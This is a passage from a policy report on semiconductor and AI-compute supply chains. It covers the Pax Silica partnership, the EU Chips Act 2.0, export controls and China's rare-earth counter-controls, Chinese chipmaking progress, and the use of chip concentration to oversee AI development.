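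Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, considers Pax Silica the best available forum for such cooperation but finds few tangible results. Its projects include a training scheme with Stanford University, an industrial zone in the Philippines and a digital system for checking cargo in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department announced a $250 million fund in March, but that public records do not establish how much of it Congress has approved or officials have spent. Bean says the government asked Congress for $50 billion for the Panama project, but the grant notice caps each award at $50 million, so Bean's figure is probably a thousand times too high.

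On 15 November 2026 ten of the partners also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. It defines the technologies and infrastructure that the partners want to protect and proposes five working groups. Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* reports that the signatories will build a joint list of critical technologies. The declaration does not include this commitment, so the working groups will presumably write the list.

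The partnership draws on a clear finding from chokepoint mapping that no country controls the whole chain. It also pays more attention to theft than most supply plans do, since its definition of sensitive technologies includes those whose theft would give an adversary a military advantage. But the ten signatories did not include Taiwan, home of TSMC, or the Netherlands, home of ASML, though the Dutch were expected to sign a week later.

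Neither declaration mentions shared stocks or rules for dividing scarce chips, the measures that would matter most in the first months of a crisis. Sharing stocks protects better against coercion than against accidents at a sole supplier. Suppose ten countries use a material at the same rate and each holds four weeks' stock. If an exporter embargoes one of them, the other nine could supply it for 36 weeks after its own stock ran out, though this would empty their own reserves. If the only factory making the material burns down, all ten run out after four weeks, whether or not they share.

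### Mapping and monitoring in Europe

The European Union adopted its first Chips Act in 2023, aiming to raise its share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030. Under the third part of the Act, national authorities and the European Commission map the industry, watch for early signs of shortage and meet in the European Semiconductor Board. The Commission can compel companies to answer questions only after EU governments have formally declared a crisis.

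The European Court of Auditors concluded in *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) that the production target was very unlikely to be met, citing the Commission's own forecast of an 11.7 percent share in 2030. It also noted that the Commission controlled only about 5 percent of the €86 billion of expected funding, while national governments and companies controlled most of the rest. *Chips act 2.0* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, adds that the 2023 Act concentrated on very large factories and gave too little attention to packaging, materials, advanced design and industrial demand. The US government made much the same choice with its factory grants.

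The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0*, proposed on 3 June 2026 to replace the first Chips Act, lists the Nexperia dispute among the shocks that exposed Europe's dependence, and states that the EU produces less than 10 percent of the world's chips. According to a footnote, that figure counts the revenue of companies with headquarters in the EU, including makers of software, equipment and materials. TSMC's new plant in Dresden would therefore not raise it, even though the plant would help European carmakers if shipping from Asia stopped. This makes the figure the wrong measure of a government's progress on security of supply.

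The Commission considers the present system too dependent on companies volunteering data outside crises, according to Digital Watch's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen semiconductor ecosystem*. It wants to support a platform where companies would pool aggregated information that is not commercially sensitive to build a digital model of the supply chain. The proposal would also let the Commission question individual companies after an alert, even if no crisis has been declared.

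Companies that join the platform would not have to answer those questions. The exemption should attract members, but it could protect the suppliers that officials most need to ask about. The only maker of a chemical could join, contribute to an industry total and decline to say how much stock it holds. If the exemption is kept, the platform will have to collect enough detail about such firms to make up for the missing answers, and the firms will probably consider that detail sensitive.

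The Chips Act 2.0 proposal was still at first reading in November 2026, according to *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) from the legislative tracker BILL. It has been assigned to Parliament's industry committee. The European Parliament's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), which appraises the Commission's supporting analysis, accepts that authorities have too little information on supply chains. But it criticizes the Commission for setting no operational objectives and saying too little about the limits of its data.

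Kleinhans would instead have governments map long-term dependencies and industry watch for short-term shortages. Companies see their orders and inventories every day, while official surveys are slow. The Commerce Department took four months to publish the answers to its 2021 request for information.

Governments could have identified Nexperia's reliance on packaging in China years before the dispute by mapping its supply chain. Even perfect daily monitoring would have given little warning, because China imposed its export ban only four days after the Dutch intervention. It would have been more useful to consult a map of the supply chain before intervening.

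But leaving the shortage to industry also worked badly. Honda stopped its Mexican plant 24 days after the ban, and in those weeks officials needed to know which parts makers had stock and which replacement chips carmakers had already approved. Each company knew its own position, but Volkswagen was exposed only through its suppliers and could not have worked out the risk from its own records. Companies also could not monitor the cause, because two governments had created the shortage.

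A reasonable compromise would be for governments to ask in advance where each of a short list of inputs is packaged, which alternatives customers have approved, and how many weeks of stock they hold. This would go further than Kleinhans's division of labour allows but involve much less than continuous surveillance of the whole industry. The Commission's proposal could lead to something similar, although its questions would begin only after an alert.

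### Plans for AI compute

An older way for governments to secure scarce goods is to move their own orders to the front of the queue. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require American companies to fill defence orders before commercial ones. Under agreements with the US, the defence ministries of allies including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands can also ask for priority deliveries. Since companies ship millions of accelerators a year, a military order for a few thousand would barely delay other buyers. A priority order to Nvidia would change who receives its chips, but it would not give the US government authority over TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan or SK hynix's memory plants in South Korea.

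Europe's version has less reach. The 2023 Act lets the Commission impose priority orders in a crisis on certain plants, mainly ones with a special legal status or public support. The new proposal keeps priority orders and adds to the existing tools for joint purchasing. The plants subject to these orders make chips for cars, industry and power supplies, so a European hospital or army that needed AI accelerators would depend on how American designers divided their output, and possibly on what the US government told them to do.

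US plans for AI compute have mostly prioritised data centres. The Section 232 proclamation describes imported AI chips as a security threat but exempts them from the tariff if they go into American data centres. To qualify, a data centre must add more than 100 megawatts of load for AI, enough for roughly 50,000 current accelerators. Smaller operators would need another exemption. The policy accepts continued dependence on Taiwan in return for faster construction, although Commerce's own findings support the opposite choice.

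The exemption may not last. The proclamation required Lutnick to report to the president on the data-centre market by 1 July 2026. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) noted at the end of August that nothing had been published, though the proclamation did not require publication. Stan cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby, that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. Given its source, the estimate is probably near the high end of the plausible range. Still, it seems right that ending the exemption would hurt the economy, since few buyers could switch to American-packaged accelerators before TSMC and Amkor open their Arizona lines.

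Most countries get their AI computing from foreign cloud companies, and building data centres at home does not necessarily change that. Sim and colleagues studied Britain, where Amazon and Microsoft take 70 to 80 percent of cloud revenue and fewer than 1 percent of customers switch provider each year. They advise the government to accept this dependence, set standards that make switching easier, and give up on a national rival, citing the collapse of the British provider UKCloud. Their institute has received large donations from Larry Ellison, a founder of the American cloud company Oracle, but their economic argument is hard to dispute, since Britain accounts for only about 3 percent of world demand.

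The European Commission is more ambitious. It wants new data centres to create demand for European chips, and its highest priority is a plant that would combine leading-edge fabrication with advanced packaging, which no plant in the EU does now. Including packaging avoids the main gap in the first round of American subsidies. Paulic, in *EU wants to secure its place in global market*, puts the cost at around €30 billion, about half of what TSMC is spending in 2026. The Commission has not said which company would supply the manufacturing process.

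The Commission expects pilot production between 2030 and 2033 at the earliest. The data centres will open sooner, and each will need accelerators packaged in Taiwan with memory that comes mostly from South Korea, adding to Europe's demand for the inputs it controls least.

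## Export controls, counter-controls and adaptation

A government can also use a map of dependence to decide what to withhold from a rival, by looking for inputs that the rival needs and only friendly countries make. Japan, the United States and its allies, and China have all done this with chips or chip materials since 2019. Each attempt tested a map, because production and trade figures later gave some idea of whether the damage matched what market shares had implied.

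### Choosing what to withhold

Khan's 2021 policy brief was an early and detailed case for denying China the means to make advanced chips. For each chokepoint in the companion CSET report, Khan worked out the smallest group of countries that would have to act together. Some of the entries are:

| Input | Countries that would have to take part |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands |
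| Immersion lithography machines | Netherlands, Japan |
| Photoresists for both | Japan, United States, South Korea |
| Atomic layer etching tools | United States, Japan, Britain |
| Large silicon wafers | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea |
| Design software | United States |

Khan proposed keeping China dependent on imported chips by controlling inputs to chip factories, with controls on design software as a fallback. Khan considered lithography the best target because each type of machine suits a known range of process sizes, which makes limits easy to write, and because a factory without the right scanner has little reason to buy the other tools. Controls on photoresist, which Khan compared to printer ink cartridges, would take effect sooner because factories have to keep buying it. Chip exports for civilian use would continue under the proposal.

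Export controls can deny a target a product only if few suppliers make it and all of them take part. Suppose the target buys 15 percent of the world's supply of some tool, and a maker with 20 percent of the market stays out of the embargo. That maker can meet all of the target's demand, while its old customers buy from the makers that joined. Something similar happened in May 2019, when Washington restricted American sales to Huawei without its allies. Huawei began switching to suppliers elsewhere, and leading American chip firms lost a median 4 to 9 percent of revenue. A year later, Washington closed much of the gap by extending the rule to chips that foreign factories made with American equipment.

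Officials also have to be able to detect evasion. Khan thought smuggling of chipmaking machines unlikely, because they fill rooms, break easily and usually need the vendor's engineers to install them. Accelerators are easier to smuggle because one fits in a suitcase. Finally, controls must achieve their aim before the target finds a substitute, so Khan advised controlling only items that China could not yet make. In the earlier formula for lost production, evasion and substitutes raise r, and stockpiling in anticipation of controls raises K.

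### Japan and South Korea, 2019

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea: EUV photoresist, hydrogen fluoride for cleaning and etching wafers, and fluorinated polyimide, a film used in displays. Figures quoted at the time put Japanese firms' share of the world market at about 90 percent for the resist and the film and about 70 percent for hydrogen fluoride. South Korean chipmakers reportedly had at most three months of stock, so the market shares suggested that production lines would stop by the autumn.

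Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to almost nothing in August 2019, but no chip production line is known to have stopped. Samsung and SK hynix began using supplies from South Korean firms within months. The purest grade, a gas, took longer to replace, and a South Korean company started mass production of it in June 2020. By 2022, Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports had dropped from about 42 percent to about 8 percent. Chipmakers buy these materials under private contracts, so there is no good public record of what the switch cost them.

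Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell only from about 93 percent to 77 percent over the same four years, which fits the view that resist is much harder to replace. But this was a weak test, because Japan approved the first resist shipment in early August and never cut off the supply. Samsung also reportedly bought some resist from a Belgian joint venture of the Japanese firm JSR. Japan's rule covered shipments from Japanese territory, so counting suppliers by headquarters overstated how much supply the government could stop. Japan dropped the restrictions in March 2023, after its own hydrogen fluoride makers had lost much of their South Korean business.

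### Lithography and China

The Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China lapse in 2019. The United States restricted a wider range of chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 with limits on the better immersion machines. Khan had predicted that Chinese factories would get no further than 7 nanometres without EUV, and that if the allies also denied them everything needed for 16 nanometres and below, China would struggle to maintain the little capacity it had and would fail to build more.

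China did expand its advanced chipmaking. The foundry SMIC was making a 7-nanometre phone processor for Huawei by 2023, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts its capacity for 7 nanometres and finer at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But the denial that Khan described never fully took place. Chinese chipmakers had about a year between the American and Dutch rules to order immersion machines, and China still accounted for more than a third of ASML's machine sales in 2024. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that American tools have also been reaching China through that region, which need not involve smuggling because American toolmakers have factories there. The controls did raise costs, and in 2024 SMIC was reportedly charging 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for comparable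 processes.

The first sign of a Chinese replacement came in July 2026. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that China had begun making its own immersion machines for limited commercial use. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), citing The Information, reported that SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to receive the first machines within the year, and that ASML's shares fell by more than 7 percent on the news.

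The same article goes too far in presenting this as a refutation of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that a month earlier had put commercial-scale Chinese production in the mid-2030s. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) gives Chinese output as five machines a year, against ASML's 130. The headline of James's earlier piece gives 2038 as the date of the first viable Chinese scanner for 7-nanometre chips. Chinese firms also supply under 1 percent of the photoresist that immersion machines use, so a factory with a Chinese scanner would still depend on Japanese resist.

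Chinese EUV lithography is further off. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype EUV light source with an output of over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that it was not switched on at the show. The company expects to take another three to five years to bring it to market. ASML has used 250-watt sources in volume production since 2018, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, and a light source is only one part of the machine. Khan estimated in 2021 that a commercial Chinese EUV machine would take at least a decade, and nothing so far contradicts that.

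### Rare earths against design software, 2025

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. According to Khan, after China briefly curbed rare-earth exports in 2010, its share of mining fell from 97 percent to 71 percent by 2018, but it still processed virtually all of the ore, including ore from American mines. A map showing only mines would therefore have made the chokepoint appear to be disappearing, even though China's dominance in refining had not changed.

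The licence requirements quickly hurt buyers. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week, and the European price of dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, roughly tripled within a month. Few of the affected firms made chips, but the disruption put broad pressure on Washington. New mines and magnet plants take years to build, so buyers adapted mainly by applying for licences and waiting for approval.

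The United States retaliated in late May with several restrictions, including a licence requirement on design software that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sold to China. The requirement would have ranked among the strongest available measures on a concentration score, since the three firms dominate the market and Chinese alternatives do not cover the most advanced processes. Washington withdrew it in early July as part of a deal that restored the flow of rare earths. In those five or six weeks, Chinese designers could keep using installed software, and no drop in Chinese chip production followed. Shares in the American vendors briefly fell and those of their Chinese rivals rose. In September, Synopsys said the restrictions had disrupted new design projects in China and hurt its sales of licensed circuit designs.

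The software restriction showed little about how hard the product is to replace, because nobody had time to try. But it showed that supply restrictions can cause harm at very different speeds. A magnet shortage stops a car plant within weeks, whereas a lost software licence delays a chip that would have appeared a year or two later. The government whose restriction causes harm sooner has an advantage in bargaining, which concentration indices don't measure.

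### Gallium and germanium

China had already restricted supplies more gradually, requiring licences for gallium and germanium from August 2023 and banning sales of both, along with antimony, to the United States in December 2024. Khan had rated the gallium risk as only moderate because most chips use silicon and existing plants elsewhere could recover far more gallium than they did, so buyers could find new suppliers after a near-term rise in costs. Khan also thought drastic action by China was unlikely.

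Khan was right about the technical points but too optimistic about the politics and the timing. No large chipmaker is known to have stopped production for lack of gallium. But by January 2026 gallium cost roughly six times what American importers had paid on average in 2021, and the European price of germanium more than tripled between 2023 and late 2025. The Greek refinery project should reach full output in 2028, so what Khan called "near-term" will have taken at least five years from China's first controls.

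American buyers coped with China's export ban partly by circumventing it. Customs records that Reuters examined in 2025 showed that the United States imported more antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico in five months than in almost the three previous years combined, although neither country mines much antimony. China's controls depend on detecting evasion as much as Washington's do, and powder is easier to relabel than a lithography machine.

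### China's list of 35 technologies

The Chinese press had published its own list of chokepoints well before Khan wrote. In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper under the Ministry of Science and Technology, ran a series on 35 technologies that China had to import because it could not make them well enough or in sufficient quantity. CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021) translates an official summary. Lithography machines come first and chips second. According to the summary, the best Chinese lithography machine could print features of 90 nanometres, the standard of 2004, and the best mass-produced Chinese chips were two generations behind. Industrial software, including chip design tools, is thirteenth and photoresists are twenty-first, though the photoresist entry is mostly about display panels. The other items range from aircraft engine housings to bearing steel.

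The series also explained why the dependence persisted. According to CSET's study of the articles, many Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, bought foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and breakthroughs at Chinese universities often never became products. So a Chinese toolmaker with a passable machine had trouble finding a factory willing to try it. Foreign export controls changed that, because a factory that can't buy the foreign machine has to work with the domestic one.

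*China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies* (2025), a translation from the newsletter Baiguan, estimates that China had succeeded in 60 to 70 percent of the listed technologies by May 2025. The successes include heavy gas turbines, laser sensors for cars and landing-gear steel, while EUV lithography remains out of reach. The percentage is rough because the article sets its own standard for success. Still, several of the technologies it counts as solved were never the main target of American controls, which suggests that Chinese firms could replace imports without being forced to.

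### What Chinese toolmakers gained

ETO's figures allow a better check for chipmaking equipment. CSET used them to compare Chinese firms' shares of world sales in 2019 and 2024:

| Equipment | Change in Chinese share (percentage points) | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer polishing | +8 | United States still leads with 60% |
| Etching and cleaning | +6 | Almost 9%; in dry etching, 11% against 59% for the United States |
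| Deposition | +6 | 7% overall, but under 1% in atomic layer deposition |
| Testing | +5 | 69% of testers for simple chips, 5% of those for complex ones |
| Fabrication tools for advanced packaging | +4 | 7%, against 65% for the United States |
| Lithography | About 0 | 4% of one old type of machine |

The pattern fits Khan's 2021 prediction that China's best prospects lay outside lithography. Within deposition and testing, too, Chinese firms gained most where the machines are simpler. In etching, however, they gained more in dry etching than in wet etching, although dry etching matters more for advanced chips. China's gain in dry stripping tools, which remove used photoresist, came partly through an acquisition. China now ties with Japan as the leading supplier of these tools, but the biggest firm in the market is Mattson, an American company that a Beijing investor bought in 2016.

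These shares of world sales can rise simply because Chinese factories buy more equipment overall. China accounted for about 23 percent of world spending on chip equipment in 2019 and 42 percent in 2024, according to SEMI's totals. If Chinese makers of deposition tools sold only at home, and China's share of deposition spending matched its share of all chip equipment spending, these makers' share of the Chinese market rose from about 9 percent (2 ÷ 23) to 17 percent (7 ÷ 42). If they had stayed at 9 percent of the growing home market, their world share would have reached about 4 percent instead of 7. Under these assumptions, roughly a third of the gain would come from growth in Chinese demand and the rest from displacing foreign suppliers.

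Estimates show Chinese chip equipment makers gaining share in their home market. Caixin Global's *US House panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to China* (2025) cites the brokerage Huatai Securities for a domestic share of 21 percent in the second quarter of 2025, up six percentage points in a year. Bernstein Research, which Soha cites, expects 28 percent in 2026 and 52 percent in 2028. Government policy accounts for some of the forecast growth. Since December 2025, Beijing has required chipmakers to fill at least half of any new capacity with Chinese machines, according to a Reuters chronology in The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026).

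### Chinese AI chips in 2026

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates 4 percent for 2026 and 2 percent for 2027, even though it assumes that Huawei makes far more chips than public estimates support. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output grows faster than Huawei's, which doubles.

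High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's AI chip output. SemiAnalysis calculated that 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of SMIC's capacity by the end of 2025, would be enough for millions of Huawei processor dies. But the United States has restricted exports of advanced memory stacks to China since December 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes could raise that to 4 percent. Khan's 2021 list of chokepoints, which started the export control policy, did not include memory.

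The shortage of high-bandwidth memory shows in Chinese chip prices. Huawei raised the indicated price of its best accelerator by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, according to a September Reuters report carried by The Standard (*China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, 2026). Chinese chipmakers buy much of their memory on the grey market at several times the price elsewhere. Memory is short everywhere, so the export controls cannot explain the whole increase, but buyers outside China do not pay the grey-market premium.

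Chinese firms have meanwhile taken over most of their home market. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects them to supply 79 percent of China's AI servers in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34 percent to 21. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the AI company DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, though leading Chinese laboratories still depend largely on Nvidia's chips for training. Some of those Nvidia chips are outside the country. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting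 foreign data centres and another 7 percent from smuggled chips.

### Time bought or self-sufficiency hastened

Supporters of the controls point out that Huawei's output is only 4 percent of Nvidia's, while opponents point out that Chinese firms hold 79 percent of the Chinese market, from which Washington has excluded Nvidia's best products. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The disagreement is over what Chinese firms would have done if they had been free to keep buying those products.

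The evidence that controls sped up replacement is fairly good for ordinary tools. China's share of the polishing-tool market rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, the first full year after the October 2022 controls, and CSET thinks the controls almost certainly helped create the demand. The doubts about domestic quality in the 2018 series help explain how controls could have had this effect. *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, also credits foreign pressure for progress in photoresist and other materials.

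But CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* traces China's lithography effort to a national science plan that predates the controls by well over a decade. Lithography has been restricted the longest and shows the smallest gain, so pressure alone has not produced results. Most likely, the controls led Chinese firms to replace foreign machines sooner with ones they would have learned to make anyway, and have so far held back China's AI chips, which need lithography and memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

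Loosening American export controls would probably not restore a chokepoint that they have begun to erode, because Beijing now gives Chinese chip suppliers the protected market that the controls first gave them. In 2025 it reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules, even after Washington agreed to license it, according to AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025). That November it told data centres that had received state money to use only Chinese AI chips in new projects.

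### The controls and the truce in December 2026

Most of the restrictions Washington introduced in October 2022 remain. The main relaxation for AI accelerators came in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September 2026 that national security export controls were off the table in trade talks. The Korea Times noted that Chinese officials, who used to raise the controls regularly, left them out of their summary of that month's summit.

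On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting chips abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 accelerators, at roughly 15,800 units each. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to this list and confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November.

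China called the rule a violation of the understandings between the two presidents but did not immediately retaliate. On 24 November it extended the pause on its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls runs out on 10 January. Those controls would have applied to foreign producers that used Chinese materials, much as American rules apply to foreign foundries that use American tools. Beijing has also given itself new legal powers during the truce, including one under an April 2026 regulation to act against foreign companies that "adopt discriminatory measures" harming Chinese supply chains.

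In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. The draft seems likely to give China little leverage, because it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers and does not cover access through websites or programming interfaces. These two exceptions account for most foreign use of Chinese AI. The controls would matter more to a foreign company that wanted to install a restricted Chinese model in its own data centre. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance.

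### Concentrated supply and oversight of AI

Governments could also use chokepoints to see who is building powerful AI, without denying anyone chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, which can't be copied the way files can. Regulators can count chips and estimate their performance. Because so few firms design and make accelerators, a government could learn where most accelerators go with the cooperation of only a handful of firms. The paper discusses a registry of advanced chips and a duty on cloud companies to report very large training runs.

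The November rule puts part of this into practice by requiring exporters to obtain records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including checks for Chinese corporate ownership, and to treat a refusal to share these records as a warning sign. A regulator can demand this because the data centre has few other places to buy comparable chips.

The objection is that this method depends on concentrated supply, which export denials help to erode. Washington will get no customer records for DeepSeek's 160,000 Huawei accelerators, and Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions may encourage other countries to build their own supply, and that better algorithms will let developers do more with fewer chips. Their argument holds for now outside China, as long as Huawei's output stays at a few percent of Nvidia's. Inside China, American oversight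 is already shrinking as the foreign share of the server market falls.

Denying customers access also limits oversight, since a supplier can question only the customers it is willing to serve. The November rule creates the same problem with friendly countries. It restricts which chip designers can have advanced chips made and packaged without a licence, and Holland & Knight points out that companies headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" designers, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption. They can apply for approval, but a designer turned away by TSMC also has a new reason to want a foundry that doesn't use American tools.
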